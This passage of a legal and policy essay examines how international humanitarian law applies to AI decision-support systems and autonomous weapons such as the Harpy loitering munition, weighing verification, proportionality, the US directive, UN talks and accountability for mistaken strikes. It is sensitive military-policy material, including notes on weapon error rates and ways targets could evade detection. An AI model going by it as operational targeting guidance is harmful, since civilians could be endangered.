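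When a decision-support system flags the warehouse, the staff have a particular building to investigate. They can watch it, ask for another source and find out who lives next door. Before they launch a weapon that finds its own target, they can investigate only the category of target, the area and the weapon.

If the weapon used the program that screened the town, it would probably match the same 67 buildings, about 49 of them civilian, and no reviewer would see the matches before it acted on them. A commander who knew those figures could hardly claim to reasonably believe that whatever the weapon struck would be a lawful target. But some targets are much easier for a machine to recognise than a weapons store, and some places contain few civilian objects that a machine could mistake for them.

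### Which weapons select their own targets

Many guided weapons do not select their own targets. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates, for example, attacks whatever is there. Sari says that an anti-radiation missile fired at a particular radar does not select its target either, because it uses the radar's signals only to improve its aim at a target that someone has already chosen.

A weapon could in theory run the whole targeting cycle by itself, from discovery to positive identification. Sari considers this unrealistic for now, since even headquarters, with far more data and computing power, have automated only separate tasks. People most often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an example, which forces reportedly used in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari argues that this does not show the weapon developed or validated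 targets on board.

The legally difficult weapons lie between these extremes. People decide which category of object such a weapon may attack and describe that category in a target profile. The weapon then searches an area for objects in that category.

### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari examines two such arrangements, each modelled on an Israeli weapon. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while looking for a target. Staff program it to fly to an area and search for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of known hostile air-defence radars, and when it finds a match, it dives onto the radar. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack. Staff can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It can search for 2.5 hours, according to an analysis that Sari cites.

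Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera. Rafael says in its publicity that the bomb uses deep learning to learn the features of a target type before the strike, so that it can recognise such targets as it approaches. In its documented use, the pilot selects the type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael leaves it to the user's rules of engagement whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else. The company has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future addition.

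Sari's second arrangement goes beyond that documented use. He supposes that a weapon of this kind searches an area for several categories of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions nobody knows at launch. If it finds several targets, it ranks them and divides its attack among them. The right-hand column of the table describes this imagined weapon, not an established capability of the SPICE-250.

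| Component of verification | Harpy | Imagined weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the library of radar signatures; the weapon detects emissions in its area | People prepare profiles of several target types; the weapon searches the area with its camera and detects candidates |
| Reliability assessment | People fix how certain a match must be; the weapon compares each emission with the library | People fix how certain a match must be; the weapon classifies each object by learned features |
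| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People complete it before launch for each category, though this becomes doubtful if the weapon can change its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms that an emitter belongs to the category and strikes at once | The weapon ranks the objects it has matched, tracks the one it selects and confirms the match before impact |

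Individuation involves more for the Harpy than for the aircrew sent to strike the warehouse. The aircrew compares the building below with a folder about that same building, which analysts and lawyers have already examined. The Harpy has only the description of a class of radars to compare with the signal it detects, so its match is the only check on that particular radar.

The imagined weapon makes more of the judgement than the Harpy does, partly because it relies on less direct evidence. A radar is a target because it helps to guide air defences, and its emission shows that it is working. The Harpy's match does fairly well on Nozick's test for knowledge, because the weapon would usually have found no matching signal if no hostile radar had been operating there. A camera records shapes and colours, which are only indirect evidence of the facts that make a vehicle a military objective. An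 earthmover with a long arm might look like a gun from some angles. Shaya's radar experiments showed that learned features can fail badly in unfamiliar terrain.

The Harpy's advantage has limits. A signature identifies a type of radar but not necessarily its owner, because another state may have bought the same model. The enemy could also broadcast a false signal from somewhere else. Even a real signal doesn't show whether anyone lives beside the radar.

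The Harpy strikes as soon as it has confirmed a match, but the imagined weapon must follow a moving vehicle before striking, perhaps behind buildings and among similar vehicles, without confusing it with another. It also chooses among the vehicles it has matched, and the law can limit that choice. Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to select the one where they expect an attack to endanger civilians least.

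Sari's last concern is that a weapon that learns might alter its profiles, or lower the certainty it needs for a match, and end up attacking a category that nobody approved. Rafael's description does not establish that the SPICE-250 does this, because in that description the learning happens before the strike. Engineers cannot test a profile that changes during the mission the way they can test one that stays fixed after launch.

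### Whether a person must judge every strike beforehand

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC argues that human beings must determine whether an attack is lawful, because the rules on attacks address human commanders and combatants. Machines may still carry out technical tasks. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, no person intervenes in its selection of targets, so people have to make the legal determinations by the time they activate it.

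The ICRC concludes that each attack begins when the user activates the weapon. The user must then ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC cites as a precedent the treaty rules on mines, under which several of the duties governing attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine.

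Sari thinks this misunderstands verification. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and he finds the same focus on particular people and objects in the drafting records, military manuals and court judgments. A commander may correctly decide that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When she activates the weapon, she has no particular object to examine, so she cannot complete the verification then.

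Sari argues that if a person must complete verification before activation, and nobody can, then reserving all legal assessments for humans would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti also conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful, arguing that they cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. The ICRC and most states do not accept that conclusion, and Sari says they must therefore give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

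Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids a machine from doing the work, since the article specifies who owes the duty but not what instruments they may use to fulfil it. One objection is that the law requires attackers to treat doubtful objects as civilian, and machines cannot feel doubt. Sari replies that a weapon can follow this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. A court could then ask whether a reasonable commander would have accepted that level.

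Sari limits commanders' freedom to delegate. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal. But if involving a person would slow an attack so much that it lost its military advantage, he would allow a weapon to carry out all four components. The weapon would still have to meet the required certainty, and the military benefit would have to outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

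His dilemma is less damaging to the ICRC than it first appears, because a person can know something about every member of a group without knowing which member will matter. A grocer who has checked a whole box of eggs knows that the one a customer takes will be fresh. In the same way, an operator might know that every object her weapon could strike in a certain area is a military objective. She could then know that the strike would be lawful without knowing what it would hit:

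for every object x in the area, if the weapon could strike x, then x is a lawful target

Sari could answer that this general knowledge is not enough, because the law requires a check on the particular object. He has substantial legal evidence for that reading. But if the general statement is true and the operator has good grounds for it, she has achieved the purpose of the check.

The ICRC places the start of the attack at activation, partly because it assumes that only people may make the legal assessments, which Sari disputes. Other lawyers say the attack starts when the weapon selects a target or releases force. The ICRC also writes that users must "ensure" that all possible strikes comply with the law, although the Protocol's drafters rejected that word and required what was feasible. The ICRC softens its demand by referring to reasonably foreseeable changes, but a commander who has done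 everything feasible may still be unable to rule out every mistaken strike.

In practice, an operator needs much of the same information under either position. Sari allows a weapon to verify targets only if it can do so well enough. Somebody has to establish this before launch, because once the weapon is searching, there may be no chance to correct it. That person needs to know what the weapon will encounter and how often it confuses civilian objects with military ones.

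### An empty sea and a busy town

In a favourable example from the ICRC, a weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one. Suppose an operator sends such a weapon to search an area for two hours, and patrols and shipping records indicate that the area contains two enemy submarines and no other vessels. She can then know in advance that both submarines are military objectives and that the weapon will find nothing else there to attack.

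Now suppose that she is wrong about the shipping and four merchant ships are also in the area. If the weapon recognises 90 per cent of the submarines and wrongly matches one merchant ship in 1,000, it would on average match 1.8 submarines and 0.004 merchant ships. About 99.8 per cent of its matches would be correct, so she would still have her advance knowledge despite a fairly serious error about which vessels were there.

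It would not cover every case. A neutral state's submarine of the same class might pass through, or a crew might surrender in a way the weapon could not detect. But she can list such cases before launch and look for evidence about them, for example by asking whether any neutral navy operates nearby.

In a town, the operator would be looking for something like the lorry that left the warehouse loaded with crates. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Suppose three lorries carrying rockets and 300 other lorries cross the town in two hours. If the weapon has the same error rates as the warehouse program, it would on average match 2.7 of the rocket lorries and 15 of the others, so only 15 per cent of its matches would be correct.

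The operator can know that the weapon will probably strike a civilian lorry, even though she cannot know which one. The ICRC would forbid the launch as an indiscriminate attack, because she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. Sari would forbid it too, because the weapon cannot verify targets with enough certainty.

Better recognition of lorries would not solve the problem, because a lorry is a military objective only while the enemy uses it for military purposes or intends to. The same lorry may carry rockets in the morning and a family's furniture in the afternoon, with no difference visible from above.

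The two views lead to different conclusions about a better weapon, such as one that could detect rockets inside a closed lorry and was right 99 times out of 100 in this town. Sari would allow its use if a person could not do better without losing the military advantage. The ICRC would still object that a lorry's status depends on changing circumstances and the enemy's intentions, which a general target profile cannot capture. Much of that objection would no longer apply if a sensor really could detect the rockets, though a person might still notice a fact that the profile left out.

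The objection is harder to answer when the target is a person. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender and one raising it to fire may make similar movements. States disagree even about a white flag, which some treat as surrender and others as a request to talk. A fighter who falls wounded may gain legal protection within seconds. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Sari's argument would not ban them, but it would require a weapon to recognise these signs as well as the law requires a soldier to.

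### What limits on target, area and time achieve

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons only within strict limits on what they attack and where and how long they operate. These limits leave fewer possible outcomes after launch, so an operator can learn more about them beforehand. As with the warehouse program's flags, the share of the weapon's matches that are lawful targets depends on its error rates and on how many lawful targets and civilian objects it encounters.

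A limit on target type mainly reduces the false-positive rate. The ICRC wants these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would exclude objects that become military only through their use, purpose or location, such as a hotel housing troops. Suppose the weapon over the town looked for three purpose-built rocket launchers instead of ordinary lorries, and its false-positive rate for the 300 other vehicles was only one in 1,000. On average, it would match 2.7 launchers and 0.3 civilian vehicles, so 90 per cent of its matches would be correct.

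The limit also makes a target's legal status less likely to change during the mission, since a rocket launcher is far less likely than a lorry to become civilian. An attack within the limit can still be unwise. The three tanks that Colonel Campbell spared in Somalia were military by nature, so a weapon that recognised tanks by their shape would have identified them as targets while the children were still inside.

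Limiting the search area does not always make a match more reliable. If the operator halves her search area, the weapon may encounter half as many rocket lorries and half as many others. It would make fewer mistakes in total, but 85 per cent of its matches would still be wrong. A smaller area helps much more if she has evidence that the targets will be there. Suppose an intercepted message reveals that all three rocket lorries will use one road in a ten-minute period, when only ten other lorries will pass. The weapon would on average match 2.7 rocket lorries and 0.5 others, so 84 per cent of its matches would be correct. Her staff could also watch a single road before launch, which they could not do for a whole town.

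A time limit on the mission keeps the operator's information current. Suppose a stretch of sea has no civilian ships at launch and a 2 per cent chance of one entering each hour. The chance that at least one enters is about 5 per cent over 2.5 hours and about 38 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁴) over a day. The same information at launch may therefore give the operator excellent grounds for the shorter mission but poor grounds for the longer one.

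The limits also reduce the weapon's military value. Forces use a Harpy because they do not know where the enemy's radars are, and the enemy may keep those radars outside the permitted area. As the operator narrows the area, she comes closer to selecting the target herself. If only one object in the area could match the profile, she has in effect chosen that object before launch.

The ICRC also calls for human supervision, with enough time for a person to intervene or switch the weapon off. If the weapon can send back a picture, the operator may be able to check the object that she could not have identified at launch. However, the enemy may jam the connection, and a missile closing on a ship may leave no time to look. Without a connection, she depends almost entirely on what she learned beforehand. An investigator would therefore want her to have recorded the permitted area and period, the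 target profile, the estimate of civilian traffic, and the tests that produced the error rates.

According to the ICRC, existing practice often follows similar limits. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and in most cases only where civilians are absent. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and people supervise almost all of them in real time. The ICRC worries that this restraint is weakening as armed forces invest in loitering munitions and swarms. It cites mines as a warning, because it counts them as simple autonomous weapons and armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions.

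### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In the 2023 definitions that Sari cites, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Harpy fits the first definition. The SPICE-250 in its documented use seems to fit the second, because a pilot assigns each bomb its target.

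The directive is meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon System directive*. Some autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials. The directive does not ban developing any particular weapon, according to a statement Breaking Defense quoted when the revised version came out. The word "appropriate" leaves unclear whether an operator must be able to assess every possible strike in advance.

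A new version of the directive may already have replaced the 2023 text. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls the update "pending", and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

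CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the munition and the whole chain of software that leads to an attack, which could bring some decision-support systems under the same policy. Just Security would keep the existing structure but make the definitions more precise. It doubts that the current ones deal adequately with different kinds of target groups. An operator might select three specific lorries she has just seen leaving the warehouse, or she might select "all lorries carrying rockets in the town", a category whose members the weapon has to find. A loose definition of "group" could cover both cases.

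### The United Nations text and the November conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has negotiated over a draft called the rolling text, which the group's chair revises. Sari sets out the version of 5 June 2026. Four of that version's provisions concern what an operator must decide or know.

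| Paragraph | Provision | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and connected technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating it | What "identify" means |
| 1A | A system still qualifies if people define a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if those responsible for the attack determine the specific target or group of targets | When a group becomes a category |
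| 12 | Compliance with the law needs human judgement and control, at a level that depends on the context and the weapon, but not constant direct control | Which tasks a person must perform |
| 12A | Forces must operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human" | Whether a person must make the assessment or only answer for it |

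Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates, ranging from detecting that something is present to deciding that it is a military objective. Paragraph 1 covers a system only if it performs all three functions, so he thinks a system might fall outside the definition if a person routinely approves each target it finds. Sari would define these weapons as systems that "select and engage" targets, with selection including identification. The chair's text of May 2025 took that approach, but the December 2025 text restored "identify" as a separate function after some delegations objected.

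Paragraph 12A bears most directly on the dispute between Sari and the ICRC but does not resolve it. It can be read as requiring a person to make the legal assessment, as the ICRC argues, or as allowing a machine to carry out part of the assessment while a person remains responsible for ensuring that it is done properly. Sari reports that the chair's commentary leaves both readings open.

In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the group's July draft report as a basis for treaty negotiations. It urged states to keep the report's definition, its measures on human control, and its ban on using autonomous weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Earlier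 versions of the rolling text had included this rule. The ICRC illustrated the need for it with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes it.

The ICRC hoped that states would agree to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed such negotiations before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

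Early on 21 November, the conference settled for a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one, noting that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

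The compromise does not require states to settle the meaning of paragraph 12A before 2028, and they might not settle it even then. Existing law applies in the meantime, so an operator who activates a Harpy must do everything feasible to verify its targets, just as the commander must for the warehouse, although she cannot say in advance which radar it will strike.

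## Weighing expected civilian harm

Suppose a drone flight and an informant have now confirmed that the warehouse is full of rockets. The people who identified it as a military objective were right. The strike would still break the rule of proportionality if the expected harm to the family next door were excessive. Even if the expected harm were not excessive, the commander would break the law if she could feasibly have reduced it, for example by using a smaller bomb or waiting until the family had gone out.

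### The parts of the judgement

The commander has to estimate the harm to civilians, estimate the military advantage, and judge whether the harm is excessive. Software can help a great deal with the first task, somewhat with the second, and very little with the third.

Expected civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to homes. The ICRC (2026) counts all direct and indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, however distant in time or place, as long as the attack causes it. If the bomb is likely to break a water main, the person deciding on the strike must consider the people who will have no clean water next week. A program can model how far the blast and fragments will travel and estimate how many people are usually in the house at a given hour. Engineers can test such predictions against past explosions.

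A program can also estimate how many rockets the warehouse holds and how many the bomb would destroy. But the military value of destroying them depends on the commander's plans. Her troops will attack the town that morning, so destroying the rockets first would leave the enemy with less to fire at them. If she postponed the assault for a month, the enemy could replace the rockets, and the same strike would achieve much less. The program can take this into account only if someone has given it her plan.

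The advantage must also be concrete and direct, which the ICRC reads as excluding speculative gains, so the commander may not count a hope that losing the rockets will persuade the enemy to negotiate. Several states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to one concerted attack with defined limits.

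This approach can hide some of the harm. Suppose that ten strikes prepare the way for the assault, each with four expected civilian deaths. If the commander weighs each strike's four deaths against the value of taking the town, every strike may look acceptable although she has never considered the total of 40. If she counts the advantage of the whole operation, she should also count the expected deaths from all ten strikes.

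The final judgement is whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Lawyers often describe excessive harm as a significant imbalance, but there is no common unit for comparing lives with rockets. Courts again use the standard of the reasonable commander, and two competent commanders may disagree without either breaking the law. A program could calculate an answer only after someone had specified how many civilian lives destroying a rocket store was worth, which is what the commander has to decide.

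### Where a casualty estimate comes from

Armed forces were estimating civilian casualties long before the current AI systems. A US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction (2015) sets out five levels of estimate, and the fifth is a casualty analysis that uses a table of population densities. A Joint Chiefs of Staff training syllabus (2026) still lists a casualty estimation worksheet and tables of the distances within which each weapon may cause collateral damage.

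A density table gives evidence about a class of buildings, but it cannot show whether a particular family is at home. The 2015 instruction also warns that automated tools need accurate locations for protected places to produce valid results. Staff who report a new protected place should include the number of people who work there and their schedules, but only "if known", so a record can show where a clinic is without showing whether it is open at night.

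Estimates have also often left out secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off something in the target. If a family shares a wall with a rocket store, these explosions may matter more than the size of the bomb.

### What a single figure leaves out

The commander's slide gives an estimate of four civilian deaths. The model behind that estimate produced a range from zero to 15, and its data on who sleeps in the house are from last winter. It is now July, and families from elsewhere in town have been moving in with relatives to escape the fighting.

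The table shows one set of invented probabilities that would give this estimate, assuming the strike would kill everyone in the house. The last column shows what the probabilities might be if relatives have moved in.

| Who is in the house | Deaths | Chance on the winter data | Possible chance in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| The family of five | 5 | 35% | 40% |
| The family and ten relatives | 15 | 15% | 40% |
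| Average | | 4 deaths | 8 deaths |

Four is an average of three possible outcomes, in which the strike kills nobody, five people or 15. The figure would also be four for a house where four elderly people never went out, but the commander should treat the two cases differently. Waiting would not protect the elderly residents, though a smaller bomb or a warning might. At the house by the warehouse, someone could watch the door on the evening before the strike. If they found the house empty and it stayed empty, the expected deaths there would fall to zero.

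Reporting only the single figure also obscures a legal question. Suppose the commander would accept five deaths to destroy these rockets before the assault but would consider 15 excessive. Article 57 refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", but doesn't specify whether this means the average, the most likely result or any result that a careful officer would foresee. She could approve the strike if only the average counts. The ICRC's test of reasonable foreseeability would require her to consider the 15 deaths too, because a 15 per cent chance is hardly remote. She doesn't have to settle this question if she can have the house watched, because the duty to take feasible precautions requires her to have it watched anyway.

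She also cannot tell from the figure that the data are out of date. With the July chances, the expected number of deaths doubles, although the model and the bomb are the same. The ICRC maintains that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information until they launch the attack and, where feasible, during it. Staff who have only the number four, and don't know that it depends on an old count of the residents, may see ten extra people enter the house and not realise that the estimate no longer holds.

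A more useful slide would have two lines. The first could read "none, five or up to 15 deaths, depending on who is at home", and the second "residents last counted in January; drone available tomorrow evening".

### Whether numbers displace judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and push aside the legal reasoning and ethical deliberation that the rule requires. She sees them as the next step in a longer trend towards quantifying war. As that trend continues, she argues, measurable factors tend to overshadow humanitarian concerns that cannot be quantified.

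One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs approval from a higher level. The United States set such values for operations in Iraq and elsewhere, sometimes at zero and reportedly as high as 30, and had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. They determined who had to approve a strike and were never meant to define what the law allowed. But an officer who may accept up to five expected deaths without higher approval could easily come to treat five as the legal limit. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it.

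With a cut-off of five, the warehouse strike would need no higher approval, because the estimate is four. Nobody above the commander would learn that 15 people might die.

AI could make this worse because it produces estimates faster and for many more targets. Dorsey fears that commanders will gradually lose the ability to judge context for themselves and will approve attacks that an algorithm seems to justify but the law forbids. She accepts that the same tools can improve a commander's understanding of the battlefield and sometimes help protect civilians.

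Her argument identifies a serious risk, but people do not always defer to the estimate. The Israeli military personnel in the targeting experiment were warier of the machine when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, so a high estimate may make some officers more careful. A low estimate is more dangerous because it gives them little reason to ask what it leaves out.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, argued in 2023 that much depends on what people use the software for. She considers software unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. It would assess a new attack by its resemblance to cases in its training data, whereas the law requires a judgement based on the circumstances of the particular attack. It would also have to use numbers to compare civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common measure. Woodcock also thinks that weighing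 human life is partly a moral task, which calls for someone who is mortal.

She is concerned with human agency, by which she means the part people play in a practice such as legal reasoning. Commanders learn what is reasonable from their training, their legal advisers and earlier decisions, and they develop that shared understanding by reasoning about new cases. If a program supplied the conclusions, commanders would still sign the orders, but they and their staff would no longer do the reasoning.

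Even if a program were tested until its verdicts matched those of experienced commanders, Woodcock would object that the law requires a certain quality of reasoning as well as an acceptable result. Such a program would also be hard to train, because developers would need many past strikes with agreed verdicts, and reasonable commanders disagree about close cases. The program's verdicts would reflect the values of whoever had labelled the examples.

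Woodcock objects less to software that only supplies information, such as the number of civilians near a target, but she warns that its errors, biases and opacity can still shape the commander's reasoning. The model's winter data would affect that reasoning if the commander never found out about them.

### The case for explicit estimates

A commander without a model still estimates the harm, but in her head. If she writes "low risk to civilians", one colleague may take this to mean one death and another ten. If she gives a figure with a range, her meaning is clearer and her staff can challenge the estimate. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) treats a rigorous estimate as essential before any use of weapons, because it helps the decision-maker weigh the risk against the expected advantage.

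Some people who work to protect civilians defend even the cut-off values. Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the trade publication Defense Daily that such a value was a "forcing mechanism". Without it or something similar, she said, nothing would compel officers to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. At the warehouse, the cut-off would force that discussion only if staff compared it with the whole range instead of the average.

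An explicit estimate also lets staff compare predicted deaths with the deaths later counted and correct errors, which they could not do with a note that read "low risk". Another Defense Daily report quotes the argument that recalibrating the American model would give commanders more freedom of action where it predicts too many casualties, and could correct it where it predicts too few. If a headquarters carried out 50 strikes with four expected deaths each, it should find about 200 deaths in all. If investigators counted 400, the staff would know that the model was predicting only half the deaths.

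Checking an estimate of civilian harm depends on someone counting the dead. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon considers its estimates rigorous and routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Such analysis can correct errors about blast effects, but to correct errors about who was at home, investigators have to learn who lived in the house, which is harder when a military has cut most of its civilian-harm staff.

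These are good reasons to put a number on the expected harm. They give much less support to putting a number on how much harm is excessive, where Dorsey's and Woodcock's objections are most persuasive. The commander could use the estimate and still protect her judgement from it if, before seeing the figure, she wrote down what destroying the rockets would achieve and how much civilian harm would be too much. An investigator could later compare her note with the model's output and see whether she had changed her mind to fit the number.

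### When the weapon has already been launched

If the commander sends a weapon to search the area for rocket launchers, she does not yet know who will be near the launcher it finds. Sari argues that nobody can estimate the civilian harm or the military advantage without knowing the actual target, its function and its surroundings. On his view, the proportionality rule therefore applies only once the weapon has selected a target, after launch. (The ICRC would have the user ensure before launch that every possible strike is proportionate.) Sari describes three ways an attacker could still comply with the rule.

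The first option is for the weapon to send what its sensors have detected to a human operator, who assesses the likely harm and decides whether the attack may continue. Sari thinks this will almost certainly slow the attack, and the launcher may fire while the operator is looking at the picture. The ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for omitting a feasible precaution. If another weapon would allow a person to step in and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it.

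Another possibility is to automate the assessment. Sari reports almost universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the contextual, value-based judgements it involves. A commander could try to avoid leaving those judgements to the AI by setting a limit in advance, such as no more than two civilians within range of the blast. She would then be making the value judgement herself, but for every launcher at once. Two deaths might be proportionate if a launcher is about to fire on her troops and excessive if it has broken down. The weapon would treat both launchers alike unless it could tell them apart and someone had given it a different limit for each.

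The attacker can also program the weapon to disengage whenever civilians may be affected. This demands the least of the technology, because the weapon only has to detect civilians, not weigh harm to them against anything else. It also comes close to the ICRC's recommendation to use autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. Sari says this restriction makes the weapon much less useful. He adds that avoiding all damage to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding harm to civilians. In a town, almost every launcher will be near someone's wall or parked car, and an enemy who learned how the weapon worked could protect a launcher by leaving it beside a house.

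Disengagement also fails if the weapon does not detect the civilians, who may be indoors. Suppose it finds 100 launchers, 30 of them with civilians nearby, and detects the civilians at 27 of those 30. If it raises no false alarms, it will attack 73 launchers, including three with civilians nearby. Nobody will have weighed the expected harm in those three attacks, because the weapon was supposed to avoid attacking launchers with civilians nearby.

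An attacker could combine human review with disengagement. If the weapon detected possible civilians, it would hold fire, send a picture to the operator, and attack only if she approved. Only these difficult cases would be slower. In the three undetected cases, the attack would still go ahead without her review, so she would need to know before launch how often the weapon fails to detect people.

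## Deciding who is responsible for a mistaken strike

Now suppose that nobody sent the drone. The commander approved the strike based on her slide, and the bomb destroyed a warehouse full of chairs and killed the five people next door. The developer had tested the program on very few pictures of furniture depots and said so in a test report. The official who bought the program received the report but filed it and never sent it to the headquarters.

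Each person can now point to someone else. The analyst reported what she saw, the legal adviser relied on the summary, and the commander relied on both. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who give a similar account of real air strikes. In their account, the officer who estimates casualties may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on him, the commander may believe that she acted on good information, and everyone can blame gaps in the intelligence.

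Asking who was responsible for a mistaken strike can mean asking any of four questions: whether the state broke the law, whether an individual committed a crime, whether a superior is criminally responsible for what a subordinate did, or who is morally at fault. The answers can differ, and an investigator who confuses the questions may conclude that nobody did anything wrong because nobody committed a crime.

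### When the state is responsible

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001, and *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) applies them to military AI. Armed forces are an organ of the state, so their conduct counts as the state's even if they exceed their orders. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, give guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation.

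An investigator can find a state responsible even if no one person had all the relevant information. The analyst knew that the video was old, the procurement official had the warning about furniture depots, and someone else knew that a drone was free. All of them worked for the same state. That state could have flown the drone at no risk to anyone but did not, so it failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The UN mission made the same kind of finding when it concluded that the United States failed in this duty at Minab.

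West argues that a state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty, because a state that deploys autonomous weapons accepts the risk that they will behave unpredictably. This makes it easy to attribute the weapon's conduct to the state, but the state is responsible only if that conduct also breaches a legal obligation. Forces that made every feasible check have not breached the duty of verification, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction. If a reasonable mistake is not a breach, the victims' families may have no legal claim to reparation, although the state can still choose to pay them.

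### What the crime of attacking civilians requires

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Prosecutors must prove both the act and the accused's state of mind, which under the Statute's general rule must include intent and knowledge. Bo notes that ICC judges in 2008 interpreted crimes of this kind as requiring direct intent, which means that the attacker must have meant to attack civilians.

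An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it rules out the intent the crime requires. The commander believed that the warehouse held rockets, so she did not mean to attack a civilian object. Under the Statute, her belief does not have to be reasonable, although judges may doubt that she sincerely held an absurd one. A careless commander can therefore breach the duty to verify without committing this crime. She may still face punishment under national military law, for example for dereliction of duty.

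Recklessness is worse than carelessness, because a reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Suppose the analyst had told the commander that the crates were as likely to hold chairs as rockets, and she had ordered the strike anyway to keep to her timetable. Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness satisfies the mental element of the crime of attacking civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it could, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, but ICC judges have generally interpreted their own Statute more strictly. The UN mission's finding that the United States knew of a substantial risk at Minab fits recklessness better than direct intent.

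Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. The commander would have been wilfully blind if the analyst had offered to show her a frame with chairs in it and she had replied that she would rather not see it before the attack. Many national courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, since otherwise people could escape guilt by refusing to look. The Rome Statute does not mention it, so it is unclear how far the ICC would follow those courts. In fact, the commander never suspected that the video was old, so her failure to ask about it was careless but not wilfully blind.

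Guilt is harder to decide when a commander knows a program's error rate. Suppose she orders strikes on all 67 flagged buildings without further checks, knowing that about 49 are probably civilian. The question is whether she is guilty if she is practically certain that many of the buildings are civilian but does not know that any particular one is.

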